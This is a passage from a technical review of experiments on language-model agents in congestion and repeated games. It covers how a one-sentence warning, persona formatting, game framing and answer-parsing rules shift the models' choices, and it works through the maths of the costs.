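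Each choice also came with a one-sentence reason. In one run with the warning, 89 percent of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61 percent under the tip alone. Although they aren't proof, these reasons fit the pattern of the choices.

The drivers responded more to the current message than to their past. In five further runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times at round 31. At least 96 percent of the drivers took the road that had been nearly empty in the previous round, so the jam moved there and travel times stayed above 93 minutes for that round. After some smaller swings, the average fell to between 67 and 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50. When the researchers made the reverse switch, all 50 drivers avoided the named road in the first round with the warning. The original comparison of the tip with and without the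 warning isolates the effect of the warning sentence, but these switches don't, because they also changed words to numbers or numbers to words.

### Dividing the lost time into bias and variation

The formula for travel time makes it possible to say exactly how an uneven split turns into lost minutes. Let p be the share of drivers on Route A. These drivers take 20 + 80p minutes and the rest take 20 + 80(1 − p), so the average over all drivers is

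p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²].

Now write p as ½ + d, where d is the departure from an even split. Then p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2d², and the average is 60 + 160d². Over many rounds,

mean travel time = 60 + 160 × the mean of d².

A 47–3 split has d = 0.44 and an average travel time of 91 minutes. Squaring d prevents crowding on Route A one day from cancelling out crowding on Route B the next, which happened in the average route counts for GPT-4o on the two-road network.

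To divide the lost time into two parts, Ezaki and colleagues use f, the share of drivers who take the road that was quieter the day before. Since f is always equal to either p or 1 − p, its squared distance from one half is also d². The mean of a squared distance equals the square of the mean distance plus the variance, so

mean travel time = 60 + 160 × (mean of f − ½)² + 160 × (variance of f).

The first addition is the cost of a lasting bias towards or away from the quieter road. The second is the cost of varying from day to day in how many drivers take it. (Days that follow an exact tie drop out, because neither road was quieter.)

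| Broadcast | Minutes lost to bias | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | about 6 | about 5 |
| Tip | 0.4 | about 4 |
| Tip and warning | 34.1 | 0.2 |

The group without a report lost almost nothing to variation, even though its traffic swung from one road to the other every day, because nearly everyone took the previous day's quieter road every time. If the same calculation used p, the share on Route A, nearly all of this group's loss would count as variation and nearly all of the warned group's as bias, but the total would not change. The division is useful for describing how drivers respond to information, but "bias" and "variation" have no meaning here until someone specifies what is being averaged.

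### More numbers, other wordings and fewer warnings

Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning helped only a little, which suggests that a lack of evidence was not the drivers' main problem with it. The share of drivers on the quieter road rose from 4 to 13 percent, and the mean travel time fell from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding the same numbers to the tip alone made matters worse. The share rose from 54 to 82 percent, the traffic began to swing between the roads, and the mean travel time rose from 64 to 80 minutes. Drivers moved towards the quieter road in both cases, but with the tip, enough of them were already using it.

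The warning had a large effect in every phrasing, but the size of the effect also depended on details of wording that a researcher might consider trivial. The researchers tried two other phrasings of the tip and warning, with three runs each. One gave 95 minutes, the same as the original, and the other, which ended with a note that the road might not stay clear, gave 83. A more emphatic version gave 99.8 minutes, with nearly every driver on one road.

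Warning 12 or 25 of the 50 drivers reduced congestion, but warning 38 increased it. The average travel time was 71 minutes when nobody was warned. It was 63.5 minutes when 12 drivers received the tip and warning and the other 38 received the travel times. With 25 warned drivers it was 67 minutes, and with 38 it was 78.

This works because the two messages bias drivers in opposite directions. About 70 percent of drivers given travel times take the quieter road, but only 4 percent of warned drivers do. If each group kept its habits, warning about 30 percent of drivers would put half of all drivers on the quieter road. That is roughly the percentage at which travel time was lowest, but the calculation predicts a time of almost exactly 60 minutes. The actual time was slightly longer because the share on the quieter road still varied from day to day and each group may have reacted to the other.

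### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip alone and the tip with the warning on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna. They also varied the reasoning setting, which determines how much a model may reason before answering. The table gives averages over five runs. They call a run frozen if the split is at least 75–25 on average, no more than 20 percent of drivers change roads each day, and the same road is busier for at least ten rounds in a row.

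| Model and setting | Minutes, tip | Minutes, tip and warning | On the named road, tip | On the named road, tip and warning | Frozen runs, tip / tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% | 0 / 0 |
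| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 36% | 19% | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% | 5 / 5 |

In every row but the last, the warning reduced the share of drivers on the named road. Its effect on travel time varied much more. The warning added only 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini, but both already avoided the named road under the tip alone and were slow with both messages, so the small increases don't show that they drove well. The warning increased their bias, which added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also made their behaviour steadier, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

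Three of Claude's five runs with the warning were similar to the runs labeled "frozen". They had splits of about 90–10 or more uneven, and missed the label only because slightly more than 20 percent of the drivers changed roads each day.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini much less vulnerable to the warning, though it still lost time to it in all ten pairs of runs. With GPT-6 Luna, reasoning had the opposite effect. Under the tip alone, Luna's drivers averaged 68 minutes without reasoning and 92 with it. At its default setting Luna crowded onto one road without any warning, and the warning made no consistent difference. (This is awkward for anyone who wants to rank the two models, since the order depends on a setting.)

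A likely explanation is that Luna's own reasoning produced the same warning. Every prompt in the study, whatever the broadcast, told drivers to think about how others might react to the same information. A model that follows this instruction and has room to reason can easily conclude that everyone will rush to the named road. In one of Luna's runs with the tip alone, 88 percent of the stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, about the same share as for GPT-5.4 mini with the warning.

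Every prompt told the drivers to anticipate one another, so that instruction can't explain the difference between the broadcasts. But the warning may have such a large effect only on drivers who have been given the instruction. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may favour this kind of response, and they did not test a version without the instruction.

### Copies that have to choose differently

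A driver who thinks one step ahead takes the quieter road. A driver who thinks two steps ahead expects the others to take it and stays away, and one who thinks three steps ahead expects them to stay away and takes it. None of these steps is wrong in itself, but if all 50 drivers stop at the same one, they end up in the same traffic jam. More reasoning can help only if it leads drivers to choose different roads.

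Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem without roads or history. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name something, such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some had no incentive beyond giving a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another player's answer, and some for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

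| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models understood the task, since copies gave the same answer much less often when matching lost them the reward. Their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, which is sensible, but two copies looking for an obscure answer often find the same one. Copies can give different answers only through chance or some difference between the players.

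Their measure is closely related to travel time on Ezaki and colleagues' roads. If p is the share of drivers on Route A, then p² + (1 − p)² is the probability that two drivers picked at random took the same road (counting the case where the same driver is picked twice). The formula from the previous derivation therefore becomes

mean travel time = 20 + 80 × the agreement rate.

On two equal roads, congestion measures how often drivers make the same choice. A mean travel time of 60 minutes corresponds to 50 percent agreement, 64 minutes to 55 percent and 95 minutes to 94 percent. The percentages from the two studies are not comparable, though, because two people choosing at random agree half the time on roads but rarely when they can name any city in the world.

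Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of making copies of a model give different answers. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points. Raising the temperature helped, and so did giving the models personas based on the human participants, but people still did better. Having the model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked best, with two copies agreeing 12 percent of the time. The models can produce enough variety when someone tells them how, but they don't usually choose this method themselves. All the main data come from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

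There is some evidence that copies of a model can use their player labels to make different choices, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model that they were the same model, then had them play a single round of various games. In games that reward the players for choosing differently, several small open models scored close to the worst possible result. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the benchmark equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Two players who follow the same rule can't do this well, even if the rule involves chance, so the copies most likely used the fact that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

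Ezaki and colleagues' prompts also gave each driver a number. If odd-numbered drivers had taken Route A and even-numbered drivers Route B, traffic would have been balanced every day. Nothing in the results suggests that the drivers found this rule. Coordinating this way is harder than with two players, because the rule works only if nearly everyone guesses it.

In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 players pick one of two sides over many rounds. Each round, those on the less popular side win a point and the others lose one. The players were a varying mix of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Pro players' choices correlated with one another at about 0.25, while the Flash-Lite players' choices were almost uncorrelated. A single Pro player earned 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite players around it. When there were six Pro players,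 each earned 0.33 points a round less than the Flash-Lite players. When all 11 were Pro, each lost 0.40 points a round, compared with about 0.25 if they had chosen by coin toss.

Chong and colleagues then gave each player a private random number to use or ignore. The numbers made the Pro players less alike in two of the three mixed groups where this could be measured, but they did not restore the Pro players' advantage, and few choices seemed to follow them. These figures are rough because each combination had only one to three runs. They fit the road results, though, and suggest that a source of randomness is of little use to a model that doesn't base its choices on it.

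### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people for the same road game, in 12 groups of 20 that played 40 rounds. Half the groups received the travel times, and the other half received the tip and warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if the 20 drivers had chosen their roads by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini drivers averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

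On average, people took the quieter road 51 percent of the time with either message, but individuals weren't choosing at random. Some took it most of the time and others mostly avoided it, and these habits were quite stable. Under the warning, the correlation between people's tendencies in the first and second halves of the game was 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the model's drivers. Eleven of 120 people with the warning took the named road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 model drivers. The groups of people probably stayed balanced because followers and avoiders offset one another, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

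Several differences between the two studies complicate the comparison. Only the model was instructed to think about how other drivers might react. This is a serious confound, because the model seems to have gone wrong in anticipating others. People could also earn up to £2 on top of their £4.50 fee by keeping their own travel time low, whereas the model's prompt did not include an instruction to minimise travel time and only described how much slow commutes bothered the driver. People also had 10 or 15 seconds to choose.

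The studies also took place at different times, but this probably matters less. Three repeats of the warning condition with GPT-5.4 mini, four weeks after the original runs, gave nearly the same results.

No group of people played with the tip alone or without a report. The human data therefore can't show how the warning sentence affects people, only that groups who received it stayed close to an even split.

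### When people share the roads with agents

In the last experiment, another 240 people played in 24 groups that also contained 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4 mini drivers. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many or which ones. The model's prompt did not mention people.

| Model drivers out of 20 | Mean time, whole group | Mean time, people | Mean time, model drivers | People on the named road |
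|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 | 91% |

The model's drivers took the named road at most 2 percent of the time in all three kinds of group, and the people compensated by taking it. When five model drivers avoid a road, 10 of the 15 people (67 percent) have to take it to balance the traffic, and an average of 65 percent did. When 15 model drivers are on one road, the five people do best if they all take the other. The people then need 40 minutes and the model drivers 80, close to the measured 44 and 80. A model driver who switched alone would have needed only 44 minutes.

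People learned this during the game. In the groups with 15 model drivers, the share of people who took the named road rose from 62 percent in rounds 2–5 to 95 percent in rounds 31–40. They didn't need to know who they were playing with, because leaving a road after a slow trip and staying after a fast one would have been enough. When asked afterwards what share of their group was AI, people guessed 63 percent on average when it was 25 percent, and 69 percent when it was 75 percent.

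With ten model drivers, the average trip for the whole group took 62 minutes, the same as in the all-human groups, which obscures the fact that the model drivers' trips took nine minutes longer than the people's. If the model drivers had been acting for clients, those clients' slower trips would have allowed the other players to travel faster.

Traffic became more uneven as the number of model drivers rose (p = 0.004 in the researchers' planned test). The test assumes that eight sets of three groups are independent, but some of these sets recruited people during the same periods, and the groups that needed the most people filled up first. When the researchers allowed for shared recruitment periods, too few independent units remained for any result to be significant. The gap in travel times with 15 model drivers depends much less on this test, because if all 15 take the same road, their trips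 last at least 80 minutes, whoever the five human drivers are.

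## Wording, personas, labels and answer formats

The one-sentence warning that sent most of 50 simulated drivers onto one road contained a prediction about the other drivers. In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers have caused shifts of a similar size with text that gives a player almost no new information, such as a persona written as a list instead of prose. The payoffs stay the same, so a player who considers only the payoffs should play the same way.

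### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They gave both copies a persona that told them to be strategic, written as two sentences of prose, a bullet list, or a table with a label in front of each line. They ran each version 30 times per model. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of its moves with the prose, 23.0 percent with the bullet list and 97.0 percent with the table.

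The next table shows how much cooperation changed in all four models, in percentage points, when one of the other formats replaced the prose. Only GPT-5.2's small change with the table format could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

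The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop with the bullet list is 62 to 88 points. That is wide for 30 runs, so the runs must have differed a lot, and some pairs with the bullet list probably cooperated for much of the game. All three versions tell the player to maximise its long-term payoff, but GPT-5.2 earned 1.48 points less per round with the bullet list than with the prose, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 3.

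### Whether the three versions mean the same

An earlier paper from the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), describes the formats as preserving the same content. That is nearly true. The bullet list and the table contain the same four phrases, and the prose differs slightly:

| Prose | Bullet list and table | Label, in the table only |
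|---|---|---|
| "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

In the prose, competitiveness is an afterthought at the end of a sentence. In the bullet list, it is a separate instruction on the same level as the long-term payoff, so a reader could think that beating the opponent matters as much as earning points. The table uses the same words but labels the payoff as the goal and competitiveness as a matter of style. GPT-5.2 may therefore have responded to meaning, since only the prose and the table make the payoff the main aim.

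Claude's results roughly fit this reading, but Gemini's don't. Gemini cooperated about 36 points less with either the list or the table, as if only the break from prose mattered. DeepSeek's results changed little with the bullet list and more with the table. A small difference in meaning can't explain all of these patterns unless the models interpret the same English phrases quite differently. A better test would keep the prose word for word and put a bullet in front of each clause. Ye and colleagues report no such version.

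The list and prose versions of the persona differ at most slightly in meaning, but a researcher who used the list would have reported that GPT-5.2 mostly defects against a copy of itself, while one who used the prose version would have reported almost perfect cooperation.

### Against programs and against a copy

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, one that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. They measured how much the persona format changed the model's cooperation with each program, regardless of direction, and averaged the four figures.

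Replacing the prose with the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average against the programs and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. The change was also larger against a copy for Claude (77.7 points, compared with 31.5 against the programs) and Gemini (35.7 compared with 7.0), but smaller for DeepSeek (1.3 compared with 10.1).

Retaliation can produce this kind of growth. Suppose a player uses grim trigger but has a 20 percent chance of defecting in round one. Against a program that always cooperates, this lowers the player's average cooperation rate over ten rounds by 2 percentage points, because it returns to cooperating in round two. If two such players meet, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one defects in round one, and then nearly all the remaining moves are defections. The average cooperation rate falls by about 33 points.

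Replacing the prose with the table had the opposite pattern for GPT-5.2, whose cooperation changed by 58.9 points against the programs but only 1.2 against a copy. Part of this difference may be because the format changed how GPT-5.2 treats an opponent that defects, which two copies that both start by cooperating never encounter. The format must also have changed how it played against at least one of the two programs that start by cooperating, because even changes of 100 points against both the random program and the constant defector would average only 50 across the four programs.

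The prompts may explain the rest. They described a program opponent as following "a fixed external policy" and a copy of the model as another model-driven player "with the same prompt framing". A player whose persona includes an instruction to look for exploitable patterns has good reason to treat these two opponents differently. The comparison therefore changes both the opponent and its description, so the difference in results doesn't measure the effect of interaction alone. Using the same description in both cases would fix this.

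As with the history formats, testing only against programs would have been misleading. In those tests, the table appears to be the main problem and the bullet list appears to have a fairly mild effect.

### Business partners and friends

Research on framing in these games began with older models. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published the best-known study in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games inside five stories and asked for a decision 300 times in each combination. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts. One was a business meeting between chief executives, and the other was a conversation between friends who want a compromise.

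The games differ in when cooperating is the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In snowdrift, also called chicken, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's. In the stag hunt, it is the same as the other player's. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, first in the business story and then among friends.

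| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9, 32 | 0, 99 | 3, 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13, 34 | 0, 99 | 14, 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17, 34 | 82, 100 | 57, 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19, 43 | 100, 100 | 86, 100 |

Changing the story completely reversed GPT-4's choice in the two games where a player can gain by defecting on a cooperator. In the prisoner's delight, where a player can't gain this way, GPT-4 cooperated every time in both stories.

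Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn these rates into a robustness score, which is 1 if a model plays the same way in both stories. GPT-3.5 scores highest, at 0.97, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.65. But GPT-3.5 also rejected the dominant option in the prisoner's delight most of the time, so its score reflects a weak response to the payoffs as well as to the story. The researchers themselves note that robustness isn't the same as skill.

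The friendly story raised cooperation by an average of 44 points across the twelve combinations, but their headline figure is 30.7 because they cut every effect by 30 percent to be conservative. They don't present this cut as an estimate of how badly they might have misread the charts, so the confidence interval of 29.7 to 31.6 is narrow only because it leaves out the main uncertainty. The rates in the table are a better guide than the headline figure.

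### Moral and risk versions

Ye and colleagues tested framing on newer models in their ten-round game. They always described the persona in prose. The canonical version names the prisoner's dilemma and calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version drops the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". The risk version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier.

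Between two copies of GPT-5.2, the moral version raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the canonical one. The risk version raised it by 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Claude's cooperation rose by 0.8 points with the moral version and 3.3 with the risk version, and only the second change was statistically significant. DeepSeek's cooperation rose by 2.2 points with the moral version and fell by 6.7 with the risk version. Gemini's cooperation fell by 9.0 points with the moral version and 7.5 with the risk version, but neither change was significant.

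The risk version calls cooperation the safer move, although a cooperator can get 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. Defection is riskier only in the sense that its two payoffs are further apart. A player who believes the prompt is therefore misled about the payoffs, so a change in its play is not purely a response to tone.

The figures for GPT-5.2 also point to a wording effect that the study doesn't discuss. Cooperation can't exceed 100 percent, so if the moral version raised it by 19.3 points, the canonical version produced at most 80.7 percent. The same prose persona produced 98.2 percent in the persona experiment, which also used conventional game language. Some other difference between the prompts must have changed cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moral framing did. One possible cause is that the canonical text tells the model to maximise total points,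 while the general prompt printed for two-player games asks for "a reasonable action".

### Familiar labels and unfamiliar payoffs

A model's training data may contain thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model could play well, or at least conventionally, by recognising the game instead of working out what the payoffs reward. Some researchers try to prevent this by disguising the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game and calls the moves blue and yellow. For rock-paper-scissors, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* replaces the usual move names because models favour some of them, and avoids numbers because models pick 1 more often than 2 or 3.

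*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tests for recognition by changing the labels and payoffs of a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, two cooperators earn 4 points each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 6 while the other player earns 1. One altered version keeps these payoffs but replaces the labels C and D with the stag hunt's S and H, for stag and hare. Another keeps C and D but uses stag-hunt payoffs, so that two cooperators earn 6 each and a lone defector earns only 4. A third changes both, which makes it an ordinary stag hunt.

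The published results for two of these versions are almost certainly swapped. The table for the version with only new labels shows many pairings in which both players earned 96 points, but two cooperators earn 16 × 4 = 64 each with those payoffs. In the table for the version with both changes, the highest score is 64, although cooperators in a stag hunt earn 96. The paper's discussion is based on the wrong captions, so it includes praise for models that scored 96 in a game where two players can't both do so.

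The next table swaps the two sets of results. It gives the average points when a model played another copy of itself, over nine combinations of three basic prompts. Mutual defection earns 32 points in every column.

| Model | Dilemma, C and D | Dilemma, S and H | Stag hunt, C and D | Stag hunt, S and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
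| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |

With the correction, the results for Mistral Large suggest that it relied partly on recognition. It earned more in both games when the payoffs had their usual labels, by 20 points in the stag hunt. Claude Sonnet 4 shows a similar pattern. These averages are rough, since each combination seems to have had only five games and scores often varied widely between games. The stag-hunt comparison also assumes that the remaining table has the right caption.

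Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round with both the original and the new payoffs. The same 16 moves earn 64 points with the original payoffs and 96 with the new ones. Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 as a sign that the models noticed the new incentives, but a model that ignored the payoffs and always cooperated would have scored the same.

A program that alternates between defection and cooperation makes a better test, because the best reply to it changes with the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is best and earns 64 points. In the stag hunt, constant defection earns 48, constant cooperation earns 56, and following the alternation earns 64. DeepSeek R1 averaged between 61 and 64 in the dilemma and between 48 and 49 in the stag hunt with the old labels, almost exactly what constant defection earns in each game. It most likely kept defecting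 in the stag hunt even though defection was no longer the best strategy. With the three basic prompts, no model averaged more than 54 in the stag hunt, which is less than constant cooperation earns.

The altered rock-paper-scissors game has a trap for experimenters as well as for players. Paper beats rock for 3 points instead of 1, and the other two wins stay at 1. According to Georgousis and colleagues, a model that understands the change should shift towards the moves with higher rewards. Paper looks like that move, but if everyone plays more paper, scissors becomes more profitable. In equilibrium all three moves must earn the same on average. If r, p and s are the opponent's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the three averages are:

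- rock: s − 3p
- paper: 3r − s
- scissors: p − r

The three moves have equal expected payoffs when r and p are one fifth each and s is three fifths. Scissors is therefore the move to play most often, although it has no part in the tripled win. Many models played each move close to one third of the time. This is a mistake, because an opponent who always played paper would take two thirds of a point per round from them on average, or 16 points over the 24 rounds. The mistake doesn't show up in the average scores when two such models play each other, since both still average zero.

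### English and other units

Playing a game in another language changes nearly all the words. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) set models from around 2024 against each other as attackers and defenders in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of points. Penalties were generally lower in English, which its researchers attribute to steadier cooperation in the models' main training language. That is possible, but translations of "cooperate" and "defect" can carry different moral weight, so the difference may be partly a framing effect.

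Payoff units can matter too. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* changed "points" to "cents" in an inspection game to give the models a stronger incentive. People had played for points, so differences between people and models could partly reflect the change of unit. The models received no money in either case, so their incentive came only from the wording.

### Asking for a strategy instead of a move

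Having the model write a complete strategy before the game starts avoids some of these problems. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, had it turn them into computer programs, and played the programs against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. The model never receives a history of play, so the history's format can't influence it, and nobody has to interpret its answers during the game. People can also inspect a program before using it. Willis and colleagues add that models often miss simple patterns when they choose move by move, whereas many of the programs contained code to detect them.

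The wording of the request still mattered. The default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. In the refine version, GPT-4o criticised its first attempt and rewrote it. In the prose version, it first wrote a strategy for a story with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted it to the game. Each combination of attitude and prompt had 25 strategies. The table gives the average points per round for the strategy named first, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

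| Prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| Refine | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| Prose | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Suppose two people each choose whether GPT-4o writes them an aggressive or a cooperative strategy. With the default prompt, an aggressive strategy earns more than a cooperative one against an aggressive opponent (1.81 versus 1.55), so if both users choose aggression, neither has a reason to switch. With either of the other prompts, the cooperative strategy earns more against both kinds of opponent. The prompt therefore determines whether mutual aggression is an equilibrium between the users, even though the underlying game is the same.

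The refine prompt made aggressive strategies more successful, mainly by making them cooperate more, so the label "aggressive" described different behaviour depending on the prompt. Neutral strategies scored almost the same as cooperative ones throughout, which suggests that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation when the prompt doesn't specify an attitude.

Asking a model to write a strategy in advance tests how well it can plan and program. Tests of single moves are still needed, because an agent that negotiates for someone may have to react to each message as it arrives.

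### Answers the program cannot read

Researchers who ask for single moves need a rule for answers that contain no clear move. Ye and colleagues ask once more and, if the second answer is also unclear, count it as a defection. Even if such answers are rare, this rule can affect later rounds, because the other player sees the defection and may retaliate.

Suppose two grim-trigger players would otherwise cooperate for all ten rounds, but some of their answers remain unreadable after the second attempt and are recorded as defections. If this happens to 1 percent of each player's answers, the cooperation rate falls by about 9 percentage points. At 5 percent, it falls by about 35 points. Without retaliation, the losses would be 1 and 5 points.

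Ye and colleagues do not report how many answers they counted this way. The number was probably small for GPT-5.2, which cooperated in at least 97 percent of its moves with two of the three persona formats, under the same output instructions. With a less reliable model, a format that makes answers slightly messier could appear to make the model hostile.

The usual alternative is to discard unreadable answers and ask again until the model gives a valid one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* accepts only a bare B or Y. This avoids false defections but can still distort the results if whether the model adds comments depends on its choice. Suppose a model chooses to cooperate half the time, and adds an explanation that makes the answer invalid in one fifth of the cases where it chooses to defect, but never when it chooses to cooperate. If every new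 request is an independent draw, its measured cooperation rate will be 56 percent instead of 50.

Georgousis and colleagues also ask again after an invalid answer, but they publish the failure rates. Only DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large had noticeable failures, with 0.9 and 0.6 percent of answers invalid, mostly because of formatting. These low rates are reassuring in a study that repeats the question, but as the grim-trigger example shows, they could matter if the program counted invalid answers as defections. The study also limits answers to 50 tokens, even when the prompt asks the model to think step by step. That leaves room for perhaps two sentences of reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

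### People respond to framing too

A model used to simulate people should respond to the story around a game, because people do. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Players can take such a name as a hint about what others will do and what they expect in return.

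It should also reproduce the size of the effect. GPT-4's cooperation jumped from zero to 99 percent, which means there were almost no differences between individuals in either setting, while real groups of people contain both cooperators and defectors in both.

The objection doesn't apply to bullet points. In the audit procedure that Ye and colleagues propose, a feature of the prompt is relevant to a claim about people only if it corresponds to something in human life or social theory. They count the framing of a game as relevant and the format of a persona as irrelevant. A persona describes what someone is like, and writing it as prose or as a list doesn't correspond to any difference in the person. The gap between 98 and 23 percent cooperation therefore can't be a human trait that the simulation has reproduced. Even if the bullet list did change the meaning slightly, the researcher would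 still have to decide which meaning was intended before saying anything about how competitive people behave.

When a test is meant to measure strategic skill, a model's sensitivity to framing is a flaw even if people are sensitive to framing too. A friendly story can reasonably lead a player to expect cooperation in return in a repeated game, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. GPT-4 chose differently when the game was presented as a business meeting than when it was presented as a conversation among friends. At least one of those choices was therefore a mistake, unless the prompt left it unclear whether the player should care about the friend's payoff as well as its own.

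## What counts as playing well

Whether GPT-4 made a mistake when it cooperated with a friend depends on what it was supposed to achieve. Researchers judge play in repeated games by at least six standards, and the same moves can score well on one and badly on another.

| Standard | How to calculate it for one run | A case where it conflicts with another standard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from equilibrium | For each option, the gap between the number of players who chose it and the equilibrium number, added up and averaged over rounds | A 9–9 split off the free link is as far from equilibrium as possible, but costs each driver 300 points instead of 360 |
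| Own earnings | One player's total payoff, divided by the number of rounds | By never forgiving one defection, GPT-4 earned 90 points instead of 72, but the pair earned 100 instead of 154 |
| Group earnings | All players' total payoff, divided by players and rounds | The split with the highest total on the linked roads leaves 16 drivers worse off than a 9–9 split |
| Cumulative regret | Best available payoff minus actual payoff, added up over rounds | Two constant cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma have more regret than two constant defectors, and more points |
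| Stability | The number of rounds in which a player changes its choice | Drivers stuck on one road rarely switch, but have much longer trips than drivers who toss coins |
| Likeness to people | The distance between the model's distribution of choices and people's | In a guessing game with an equilibrium of 0, people average about 37 and the best guess against them is about 24 |

### Closer to equilibrium, further from the best result

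On the linked network, Goodyear and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by adding the number of drivers on O-L-D, the number on O-R-D, and 18 minus the number on the link. The sum is twice the number of drivers who avoid the link, so it ranges from 0 to 36. A round scores 36 if the drivers split 9–9 between O-L-D and O-R-D, but also if all 18 take O-L-D and pay 390 each, the worst result the network allows.

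The cheapest result for the group lies in between. Let a be the number of drivers on the narrow stretch O-L and b the number on R-D, with drivers on the link counted in both. Then a + b is 18 plus the number on the link, and the other 36 − a − b drivers each pay 210 for a wide stretch. The group's total cost is

10a² + 10b² + 210(36 − a − b).

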